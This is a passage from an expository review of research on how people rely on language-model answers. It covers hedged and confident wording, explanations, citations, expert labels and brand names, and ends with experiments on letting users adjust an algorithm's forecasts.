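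Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the test of opening words with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Each participant saw 30 questions in each of their two languages. They relied on boosted openings 66 per cent of the time in English, 55 per cent in French, 62 per cent in German and 79 per cent in Japanese. The English figure is well below the earlier 90 per cent, so the rates evidently depend on the phrases and participants.

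Participants relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English. The same people answered in both languages, so differences between national samples can't explain this. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so a Japanese hedge may signal less doubt. A developer who translates an English hedge word for word could therefore weaken the warning.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the danger by multiplying the rate at which people rely on boosted openings by the share of a model's boosted answers that are wrong. The result is 7 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25 and 55 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tested. These figures cover only boosted answers, and GPT-4o used hedges in 59 per cent of its Japanese replies. The calculation also assumes that people rely on wrong boosted answers as often as on right ones. That is reasonable for questions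 most users can't answer, such as the capital of Kiribati, but less so for questions about which they know something.

### What users think a model knows

A language model assigns probabilities to its answers, and those probabilities contain some information about which answers are wrong. Users normally see only the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with ordinary explanations from one of three models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated how often a right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one. This measure, known as AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

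| Model and type of question | AUC from the model's probabilities | AUC from users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 (Google), multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

If we assume bell curves, as d′ does, the users' figures correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 and the models' to 0.9 to 1.1. Users who read the explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, while the models' probabilities separated them moderately well.

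Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This finding is weaker, because the researchers chose questions that spread the models' probabilities evenly from low to high, and so included many that were hard for the models. The models answered only 50 to 63 per cent of the questions correctly, so someone who expected their usual accuracy would have overestimated them without being gullible. The AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of wrong answers in this way.

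In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations of varying confidence and length. Each began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of its answer, followed by a long rationale, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words, respectively. Users' confidence rose with each step in stated certainty (Bayes factors above 100). It also rose with length, both from no rationale to a short one (Bayes factor above 100) and from a short one to a long one (Bayes factor 25).

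Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely under no difference as under a difference. Participants gave probabilities rather than accepting or rejecting answers, but the pattern is consistent with a shift in criterion, in which people become readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. People became more confident with longer explanations even though the model's answer to each question stayed the same, so the extra words gave no further evidence that it was right.

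Steyvers and colleagues also simulated models whose wording matched their probabilities, by keeping only the ratings where low-probability answers said "not sure" and high-probability ones said "sure". In this subset, users' estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and the AUC rose for all three models. But nobody in the study used a system that hedged this way, and people who learned that its hedges were informative might pay more attention to them.

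Better estimates did not improve participants' answers. After reading the multiple-choice explanations, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's probabilities didn't change that, because few participants knew the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Their q in the earlier formula for final accuracy was therefore low. A parent who can ring a pharmacist has a much higher q, so a well-placed hedge helps her more.

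### Explanations with and without content

Longer answers are usually longer because they give reasons. Those reasons may satisfy a reader because they are good, or just because they are given. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine whether she could go first. When she wanted to copy only a few pages, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why she should go first.

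Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in an app that recommended meals. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan a diet for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On four of the five questions about trust, the median rating was higher with empty explanations than with none. Four of the ten people with empty explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten with real ones, but nobody without explanations did.

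With groups this small, a difference between none and four in ten would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The empty explanation also promised users the best result. It told them that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but some participants mentioned the promise when they explained their choice. The study therefore can't separate the effect of having a reason from the effect of an endorsement.

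Bad explanations can also lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier that explained its decisions, and they significantly underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to humans. The two studies may have found different results because an empty sentence gives readers little to object to, while an explanation that points to the wrong part of a picture is visibly odd.

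Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of ordinary explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, because they recorded reliance on right and wrong answers separately. In their study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model named Theta. Its answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The researchers generated the text in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so the explanations resembled those people see in practice.

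Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, so they seem to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, as in the experiment on length. Participants also felt more confident in their own answers and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is one of the easier ways to catch a mistake. Links to sources had a different effect, discussed under citations.

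People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. Contradictions are probably more common with wrong answers than with right ones. The contradictions in the study arose naturally and were not inserted at random, so the wrong answers that had them may also have been less plausible in other ways. Still, the result suggests that explanations can help users when they contain a visible flaw, though a fluent model's false explanations often don't.

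### Whether models hedge when they are wrong

Researchers chose where to put the hedges in these experiments, but a deployed model produces its own, so its hedges may be some evidence of how accurate its answers are. Several recent tests are relevant to this question.

The first problem is that models seldom hedge. According to Ulmer and colleagues, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles in 2025 and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, and hedged in only 7.5 per cent of its responses. Even if every hedged answer had been wrong, only about 36 per cent of the unhedged answers would have been right, compared with 33 per cent overall. The lack of a hedge was therefore almost no evidence of accuracy, yet people in the capital-city test relied on answers with plain openings nearly every time.

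Researchers can make models express confidence more often by asking them to. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of Llama 2, with instructions that mostly asked for some sign of certainty. The models were right on 53 per cent of the answers they gave confidently and 32 per cent of those they hedged. But these figures combine all nine models, and two of the smaller ones hedged more often than they expressed confidence. Part of the difference may come from weaker models hedging more. That part would help a user choose a model but not judge a single answer.

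The results from Rathi and colleagues allow a rough comparison within each model. They asked three models to mark their confidence on about 7,500 exam questions, and reported how often each model was right overall and how often its strongly worded answers were wrong. Dividing the odds that a boosted answer is right by the odds for all answers gives the likelihood ratio of a booster. These are the figures for English:

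| Model | Right overall | Right when boosted | Likelihood ratio of a booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% | 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4% | 62.0% | 1.11 |

GPT-4o's boosters are some evidence of accuracy, and its ratios in French, German and Japanese are similar, at 1.6 to 1.7. The Llama models' boosters are almost no evidence of accuracy, with ratios between 0.96 and 1.04 in those three languages. So a phrase such as "I'm certain" can be a modest reason to trust an answer from one model but not from another. Ulmer and colleagues found an even wider range across five commercial models, from hedges and boosters that matched correctness perfectly to ones that were inversely related to it.

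The meaning of a model's hedges may also vary by subject. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often seven models were right when they used each phrase, such as "fairly certain", on seven sets of questions. A phrase's accuracy on one set predicted its accuracy on new questions from that set with an average error of about 8 percentage points, but the error rose to about 18 points on a different set. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed a great deal between sets, with an average correlation of 0.21. A phrase's accuracy depended mostly on how hard the questions were, so "fairly certain" went with high accuracy on easy sets and low accuracy on hard ones.

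Newer models do not seem to have solved this. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often its new answers contradicted the first. For most models, the ranking of phrases by this measure looked fairly stable across subjects, but much of the stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Whether a model hedges may be more informative than which hedge it uses. Because the test measures consistency, a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as confident.

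### How training can discourage hedging

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on human preferences. People choose the better of two replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people can't check two answers about a drug dose, they have to choose partly by how the answers read. The chatbot can then learn to hedge less because they dislike hedging, even if no one intended it.

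Zhou and colleagues looked for confident wording at each stage of training. In the GPT-3 family, the versions without preference training used more hedges (expressions of uncertainty) than boosters (expressions of certainty), while the version with it used more boosters than hedges. Llama 2 showed a similar change. The researchers then had an open-source reward model score different opening phrases as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

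They also examined the human choices on which that reward model was trained. Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of the replies that people had preferred and 5.02 per cent of those they had rejected. Boosters were also slightly less common in preferred replies (2.72 per cent) than in rejected ones (2.95 per cent). So people had marked down hedges without favouring boosters, and the training rewards plain assertion, which readers take as confidence.

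The differences in the human data are small, and hedged replies may also have been worse in other ways. A rater who rejects "it may depend on several factors" could be objecting to its vagueness. The reward model's scores avoid that problem because only the opening phrase changed, but the model doesn't usually score fragments such as "I think it's", so the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. Preference training may also explain why answers are long. In their 2025 experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues suggest that models give explanations by default because people prefer detailed replies.

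Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that preference training made a model's answers more convincing to human evaluators working under time limits, but not more often correct, and that the evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones. This was partly because the answers contained more persuasive arguments, so wording alone doesn't explain the result.

### When a hedge is evidence

Suppose a dosing chatbot is right on 800 of every 1,000 questions. How much its hedges help a parent depends on where they appear.

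| Where the chatbot hedges | Right answers hedged (of 800) | Wrong answers hedged (of 200) | Likelihood ratio of a hedge | Chance of being right if hedged | Chance of being right if not hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 240 | 60 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Mostly on wrong answers | 80 | 80 | 0.25 | 50% | 86% |
| Same pattern, a tenth as often | 8 | 8 | 0.25 | 50% | 80.5% |

In the first row, the hedges are as uninformative as the cartoon nurse, so a parent who accepts only unhedged answers has a d′ of 0. In the second row, the chatbot hedges on 10 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, the same rates at which the invented pharmacist hesitated. The hedges may be worded as they were in the first row, but they are now evidence of whether an answer is right. A parent who follows the same rule has a d′ of about 1, without knowing about paracetamol or checking any answers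 herself.

The third row shows the effect of training that makes hedges rarer without changing where they tend to occur. Hedged answers are wrong as often as before, but only 4 per cent of wrong answers are now hedged, and a plain answer is barely more likely to be right than the average answer. A parent who had learned how far to trust plain answers from the chatbot in the second row would overestimate the accuracy of this chatbot's plain answers by about five percentage points. Developers who want hedges to be useful therefore have to check both what share of wrong answers are hedged and how often hedged answers are wrong.

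## Citations, expert labels and brands

Most people cannot check most of what others tell them, so they often judge a claim by who makes or endorses it. A parent who doesn't know the right dose of paracetamol may accept a chatbot's figure because it comes with a link to a hospital, because the app calls itself a paediatric specialist, or because a famous company made it. Relying on authority in this way is often sensible, since a hospital knows more about doses than a parent does. But the chatbot's maker put the link, title or logo on the screen, and the hospital may have had nothing to do with the answer.

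### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. Each of 303 people typed ten questions of their choice into a website, which passed them to ChatGPT and cut the replies to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some, the citations were the top Google results for the answer's text. For others, the website picked them at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

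Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The rise from none to one was statistically significant and equal to about a sixth of a standard deviation. The rise from one to five was much smaller and not significant.

The abstract reports that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests. In a regression that adjusts for age, politics and other characteristics, answers with relevant citations scored 0.394 points higher than answers with none and 0.268 points higher than answers with random citations. The estimated rise from random citations is therefore about 0.13 points. The spread of the ratings implies a standard error of about 0.1 for this difference, so the adjusted data are compatible with no rise. The true standard error is probably larger, because the regression treats some 3,000 ratings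 as independent although each person gave about ten of them.

The gap between relevant and random citations is puzzling. Citations appeared as bare numerals, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over one. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10 per cent. For the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same. To cause the whole gap, the participants who looked would have had to rate answers with random citations nearly three points lower than they otherwise would, yet their average rating was 7.55. Chance differences between the groups probably account for much of the gap. If so, random citations raised trust nearly as much as relevant ones, because hardly anyone could tell them apart.

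Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the theory of trust as anti-monitoring, in which people check because they have doubts. Checking could also cause doubt, if people found that a link had nothing to do with their question. The first explanation has some support, since people who uncovered a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers less. But few people uncovered one, and seeing a web address is a very light form of checking. More people checked when given five citations than when given one (59 of 101 participants against 24 of 96), but the extra citations did not raise trust further.

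*Human Trust in AI Search* (Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, 2025) found a similar effect in web search, using a larger, preregistered experiment on a sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI-generated search results less than ordinary ones, but reference links raised their trust in the AI results, even when the links were wrong or invented. The main outcomes were again self-reported, in this case how far participants trusted the information and how willing they were to share it. People who trusted AI results more also spent less time evaluating them, though this is a correlation. Neither experiment recorded whether anyone acted on a wrong answer because it had a citation.

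### Citations and users' preferences

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from people asking questions for their own purposes. Its website showed users two answers from anonymous AI search systems side by side and let them vote for the better one. Between March and May 2025, it collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer wins from the differences between the two.

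Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If this is in log-odds, users would choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival about 55 per cent of the time, instead of 50. A language model also read the cited pages in about 800 conversations and judged whether each page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so users seemed to reward both about equally.

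Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer that makes many claims will have more citations of both kinds, and users may like it for the claims. Systems that retrieved more pages also cited more of them, and one model won 63.9 per cent of its contests in the version that retrieved more, compared with 57.6 per cent in the other. The number of citations may therefore partly reflect how much research the system did, and it is reasonable for users to prefer more research. A vote for the better of two answers also doesn't show that the user believed either.

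Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better in the votes than their other features predicted, while answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, so the votes are not evidence that users simply defer to the most respectable source. After reading some of the losing answers, the researchers suggested that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for recent news. If so, users were judging, at least from a source's name, whether it suited their question.

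*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found the opposite pattern for the number of citations. In two collections of human judgements, people preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. They also rated answers lower when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, which can happen when a model invents a reference. Readers can spot that mismatch without leaving the page. The results for random links and mismatched lists are compatible if people react to flaws they can see but seldom look for others.

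### Sources that lower reliance on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional model Theta measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately, and its results were better for citations than for explanations. Clickable sources raised reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and lowered reliance on wrong ones. A general change in people's willingness to rely on the model would have moved both in the same direction, so the sources evidently helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

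*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that participants clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. It suggests that the sources may have helped more because they looked credible than because of what people read in them. But credible-looking links should make wrong answers more believable too. A simpler explanation is that the minority who clicked accounted for most of the effect on wrong answers. The researchers had vetted the links for quality, and a sound source often contradicts a wrong answer. If a quarter of users opened one, acceptance could fall by up to 25 percentage points even if the others ignored the sources.

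Kim and colleagues recommend providing accurate and relevant sources. Users could find mistakes in Theta's answers by following its links, which they can't do with random or invented links.

Making citations easier to check may further help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open a small window showing the analysis behind a chatbot's claim about a dataset. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. When the claim was wrong, the citations also worked better than showing the computer code, presumably because more people could follow the steps in the window. These results are for accuracy ratings, not decisions.

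### When checking is not enough

Doctors who read the cited evidence can still be misled by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a multiple-choice question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw CORA's answer, marked each passage as supporting it or not, and gave a final answer. The researchers hid the titles of the guidelines and textbook, so the doctors had to judge the text and could not defer to a famous source.

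After seeing CORA's answers, the doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same question twice.

Supportive passages were evidence that CORA was right, so a doctor who found one had good reason to trust the answer more. Three doctors rated the passages for 192 questions, and the researchers used the majority rating. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions with at least one supportive passage and 65.8 per cent of the others. These figures imply that about 85 per cent of right answers had a supportive passage, but so did about 46 per cent of wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 1.9.

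The doctors reacted strongly to that support. The table covers the cases in which only CORA or only the doctor was right at first.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor abandoned the right answer | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |
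| Final answers that were right | 101 of 144 (70.1%) | 40 of 75 (53.3%) |
| Final answers that would have been right if the doctor had always followed CORA | 121 of 144 (84.0%) | 50 of 75 (66.7%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the second row, where doctors who thought that a passage supported a wrong answer gave up a correct judgement about two times in three. The researchers call this a safety risk and argue that a citation that is on topic but doesn't establish the answer can be more dangerous than no citation.

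The last two rows complicate that conclusion, because the doctors would have done better by following CORA every time, even when the passages seemed supportive. Over the whole study, copying CORA would have produced 87.5 per cent right answers, about five percentage points more than the doctors achieved with its help. Guo and colleagues' objection to judging reliance answer by answer applies here, since a doctor who gives up a right answer for a well-supported wrong one may still have followed a good policy. But the advantage of always following CORA depends on its accuracy, and the researchers used only questions for which its search had found enough relevant material, less than half of the original set.

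The study suggests that apparent support and deference go together, but it also does not show that the citations caused the doctors to change their minds, because the researchers did not assign the support at random. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and one who was already wavering may have read an ambiguous passage more generously. The rate for abandoned right answers with apparent support rests on 23 cases, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 47 to 83 per cent.

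### What an unchecked citation can show

A parent who sees a link but doesn't open it can still learn something if the system's links usually support its answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 800 of every 1,000 dosing questions correctly and puts a link to a medicine leaflet under every answer. The linked leaflet confirms 720 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. For the other 260 answers, it gives a different figure or none.

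The link is always there, so seeing it leaves the chance that the answer is right at 80 per cent. If she opens it and finds the same dose, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. If she doesn't find the same dose, the chance falls to about 31 per cent. Opening every link would expose 180 of the 200 wrong answers. Opening one in four, about how often people clicked on Theta's sources, would expose 45.

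Now suppose another company's software compares each leaflet with the answer and shows the link only when the two agree. This chatbot shows links under 740 answers, of which 720 are right, so the parent can be 97 per cent sure of an answer with a link without opening the leaflet. But its links look the same as those of the first chatbot, so she needs other evidence, such as an independent test or her own spot checks, to find out which kind of chatbot she has.

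Existing tests suggest that a citation in an AI system's answer may not support the sentence it accompanies. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) examined four AI search engines and found that 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Only 51.5 per cent of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Newer systems may do better.

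Models without access to a search engine often invent references. In a study by Walters and Wilder (2023), summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 55 per cent of the references that GPT-3.5 wrote did not exist, against 18 per cent for GPT-4. The invented references named real journals, and they included a hyperlink more often than the real ones did (18 per cent against 5). A hyperlink therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.28 for the reference being real, which makes it evidence that the reference was invented, although readers may take it as a sign that the reference can be checked.

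Invented references remain common in some settings. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models on 40 research fields, and the share of references that did not exist ranged from 14 to 95 per cent. Of the 94 researchers who gave usable answers to its survey, 87 per cent said they always verify references from an AI system, while 42 per cent said they copy reference entries without checking. At least 29 per cent must have said both, even though the survey had already excluded three people for contradicting themselves on similar questions. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for researchers in general. But if people whose work depends on references overstate how much they check them, there is some reason to doubt a parent who says she always opens the link.

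A citation can also be correct even if the cited document did not contribute to the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, in which the document supports the claim, from a faithful one, in which the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model may answer from memory and then look for a document that seems to support the answer, which the researchers call post-rationalisation.

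Researchers tested the citations of Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a phrase to which the model had attached a citation, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. For example, the model had answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that article too. Among answers that still contained the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if the document came from an unrelated question, and 55 to 57 per cent of the time if it was already among the documents retrieved for the question.

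The abstract claims that up to 57 per cent of citations are unfaithful, but that figure is the highest rate at which a planted phrase misled the model. The test didn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations had no influence on its answers. It does show that the model sometimes attached citations by matching words.

Suppose a chatbot gives a parent a dose of paracetamol and cites a hospital's page. Whether the chatbot used that page matters if the parent relies on the hospital's reputation without opening it, but hardly matters if the parent opens it and finds the right dose. If the chatbot worked from the page, the hospital's care in writing it is some reason to believe the answer. If the chatbot chose the dose first and then found a page that mentioned paracetamol, the hospital's care is no reason to believe the dose. Ding and colleagues' website also added its relevant citations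 afterwards, by searching for pages once ChatGPT had answered.

### Expert labels

An expert label is harder to check than a citation because it gives the user no source to open. The title "paediatrician" is evidence of a person's competence because she had to pass examinations to use it, and falsely claiming it is a crime in many places. But a company can call its chatbot "your paediatric expert" without testing it.

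A company may give an AI system an expert title only by instructing the model to play that role, which may not make it more accurate. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, gave language models 162 roles, including professional ones, and asked them 2,410 factual questions. The models did no better with a role than without one. If this holds for newer models, a title that comes only from an instruction is not evidence that the answers are right.

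In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction With Decision Support Systems*, Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann (2007) told participants that an adviser was either human or automated, and either an expert or a novice. From the descriptions alone, participants trusted a human expert more than an automated expert, but an automated novice more than a human novice.

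In a second experiment, participants screened luggage with help from advisers labelled as human or automated, and as novices or experts. They could see how often the advice was right. Participants accepted more advice from the automated novice than from the human one. But when the advisers were right only 70 per cent of the time, participants relied less on the automated expert than on the human expert. Labelling a machine an expert may make its errors seem worse, so companies cannot count on the label to increase reliance.

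Some studies have found that people prefer advice from algorithms, and others that they prefer advice from people. In *Who is the Expert?*, Yoyo Hou and Malte Jung (2021) produced both results by changing only the descriptions of the person and the algorithm. The adviser's perceived competence accounted for the difference. An experiment that compares "an algorithm" with "an experienced doctor" may therefore be measuring the effect of the word "experienced" as much as any attitude to machines.

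In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical answers to patients' medical questions, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor working with AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor, and said they were less willing to follow it. A note that a doctor supervises a chatbot may therefore reassure people less than the chatbot's makers hope.

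Because the text was the same, those differences came from the label. But comparing the labels doesn't show whether "doctor" raised the ratings or "AI" lowered them. The participants were also judging somebody else's problem, and what they said they would do may not match what they would do when ill.

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025) also varied the quality of the advice. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people to evaluate medical answers from doctors and from a language model, including some that physicians had judged to be of low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were inclined to follow them, though they still valued a doctor's involvement. People who can't judge an answer's content have little basis for doubting a false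 label. A wrong answer is more dangerous when labelled as a doctor's than as a chatbot's, since Reis and colleagues' participants were more cautious about answers labelled as a chatbot's.

### Brands

A search engine's brand can affect how relevant people judge its results to be. In *The effect of brand awareness on the evaluation of search engine results* (2007), Jim Jansen and colleagues showed 32 people identical search results, in the same layout, under the names of four search engines: Google, Yahoo!, MSN and one the researchers had made themselves. The average relevance ratings for the highest-rated and lowest-rated engines differed by 25 per cent.

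The sample was small, and relevance ratings are a matter of opinion, so a logo has more room to influence them than it would answers to a question with a right answer. A longer 2009 report on the research found that the brand's effect varied with the subject of the search, and that people engaged more with the search when they used a lesser-known engine. If the same is true of chatbots, a famous name could lead users to check answers less, which would matter more than users rating each answer slightly higher.

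Bing Pan and colleagues (2007), in *In Google We Trust*, tracked students' eyes and clicks as they used Google, and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. The students still tended to click links near the top, even when those links were less relevant. The researchers concluded that students trusted Google to rank results well. The experiment did not show the same list under another company's name, so some of the effect may come from a habit of starting at the top rather than from trust in Google.

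The students had reason to trust the order of the results, because Google normally puts the more relevant ones first. A brand is a fair summary of past performance when many people have used the product for similar tasks, could see when it failed, and could leave if it failed too often. Search engines meet these conditions fairly well, since a user soon notices when the first result is useless. Chatbots meet them less well for questions such as the right dose of a medicine for a child. A parent who gets a slightly wrong figure may never find out, so her satisfaction improves the brand's reputation even though it isn't evidence that the chatbot is accurate.

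In the earlier example, a dosing chatbot picked at random was right 75 per cent of the time and a good one 90 per cent. If a company's name guaranteed that its dosing chatbot was good, choosing by name would raise expected accuracy to 90 per cent. But suppose the company is known for a chatbot that writes good emails and summaries, and 60 per cent of companies with such a reputation also make good dosing chatbots. Choosing by name then raises expected accuracy only to 78 per cent. The parent is right to prefer the famous name, but if she expects the chatbot to be as good with doses as with emails, most of her added confidence has no basis.

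A single name may also cover systems of different quality. For example, the two Llama 3.1 models that Rathi and colleagues tested differed in accuracy by about seven percentage points on the same English exam questions. Companies also often replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Users may then trust the new version because of their experience with the old one, before anyone has tested it on the task in question.

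### Rules on implied credentials

Lawmakers have begun to restrict the use of professional titles by AI systems. California's AB 489, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases, in advertising or in the system itself, that imply a licensed human health professional is providing the care or advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce the law.

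A chatbot that signs its replies "Dr Alex, MD" plainly breaks the law. A vaguer claim such as "doctor-level advice" is harder to classify, because it may imply a doctor's skill without implying that a doctor is answering. The law removes one false reason for trusting an answer but doesn't require anyone to test whether the answers are right, so a company can comply by changing "Dr Alex" to "Alex" and leaving its dosage advice unchanged.

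## Letting users make small adjustments

Some interfaces let users change an answer before accepting it. A forecasting program may let a manager adjust its sales figure slightly, and a dosing chatbot could let a parent change the suggested dose by a fraction of a millilitre. This option doesn't show that the answer is right, but in several experiments it made people much more willing to use a statistical model that many of them would otherwise have rejected. Their results usually improved too, because the models were more accurate than the people.

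### Why people reject a better algorithm

Simple formulas often predict exam results, re-offending and medical diagnoses better than people do, yet many professionals don't use them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, 31 per cent of whom used algorithms to make predictions about patients.

The same three researchers coined the term algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people chose between a human's forecasts and an algorithm's. Most people who knew nothing about the algorithm's record chose it. People who had watched it make forecasts, including its errors, were much more likely to choose the human, even if they had seen the algorithm do better than the human. Other researchers have found that people prefer algorithmic advice to human advice, so aversion is not universal.

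One explanation is that people forgive human mistakes more easily. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn suggested in 1986 that people expect algorithms to err but think humans can be perfect. Another explanation is that people expect algorithms to miss unusual cases. In the 2015 research, people thought algorithms were better at weighing information consistently and humans were better at spotting exceptions to a rule. Someone who believes both may agree that a model is better on average but still expect it to go badly wrong on the case in front of her, and so dislike being unable to step in.

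*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a review by Jason Burton and colleagues that lists a lack of perceived control among five main causes of algorithm aversion. The others are false expectations, reasoning that doesn't fit the user's own, a lack of incentives, and different ideas of what counts as a rational decision. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) puts agency and control first among the causes internal to the user.

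If people want to correct the model when it is badly wrong, the size of the change they are allowed to make should matter to them. A parent who suspects that a dose is double what it should be cannot correct it if they are only allowed to change it by 2 per cent.

### The forecasting experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict the percentile ranks of real American high-school students on a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They could use a statistical model built on the same nine facts, and they knew that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

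Before making 20 forecasts, most participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. Some had to accept them unchanged, some could adjust every forecast by a limited amount, and others could overrule any 10 of the 20. The table gives the share who chose the model.

| Experiment | Model's average error | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could |
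|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory, 288 people | 17.5 percentiles | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles each); 73% (any 10 of 20 forecasts) |
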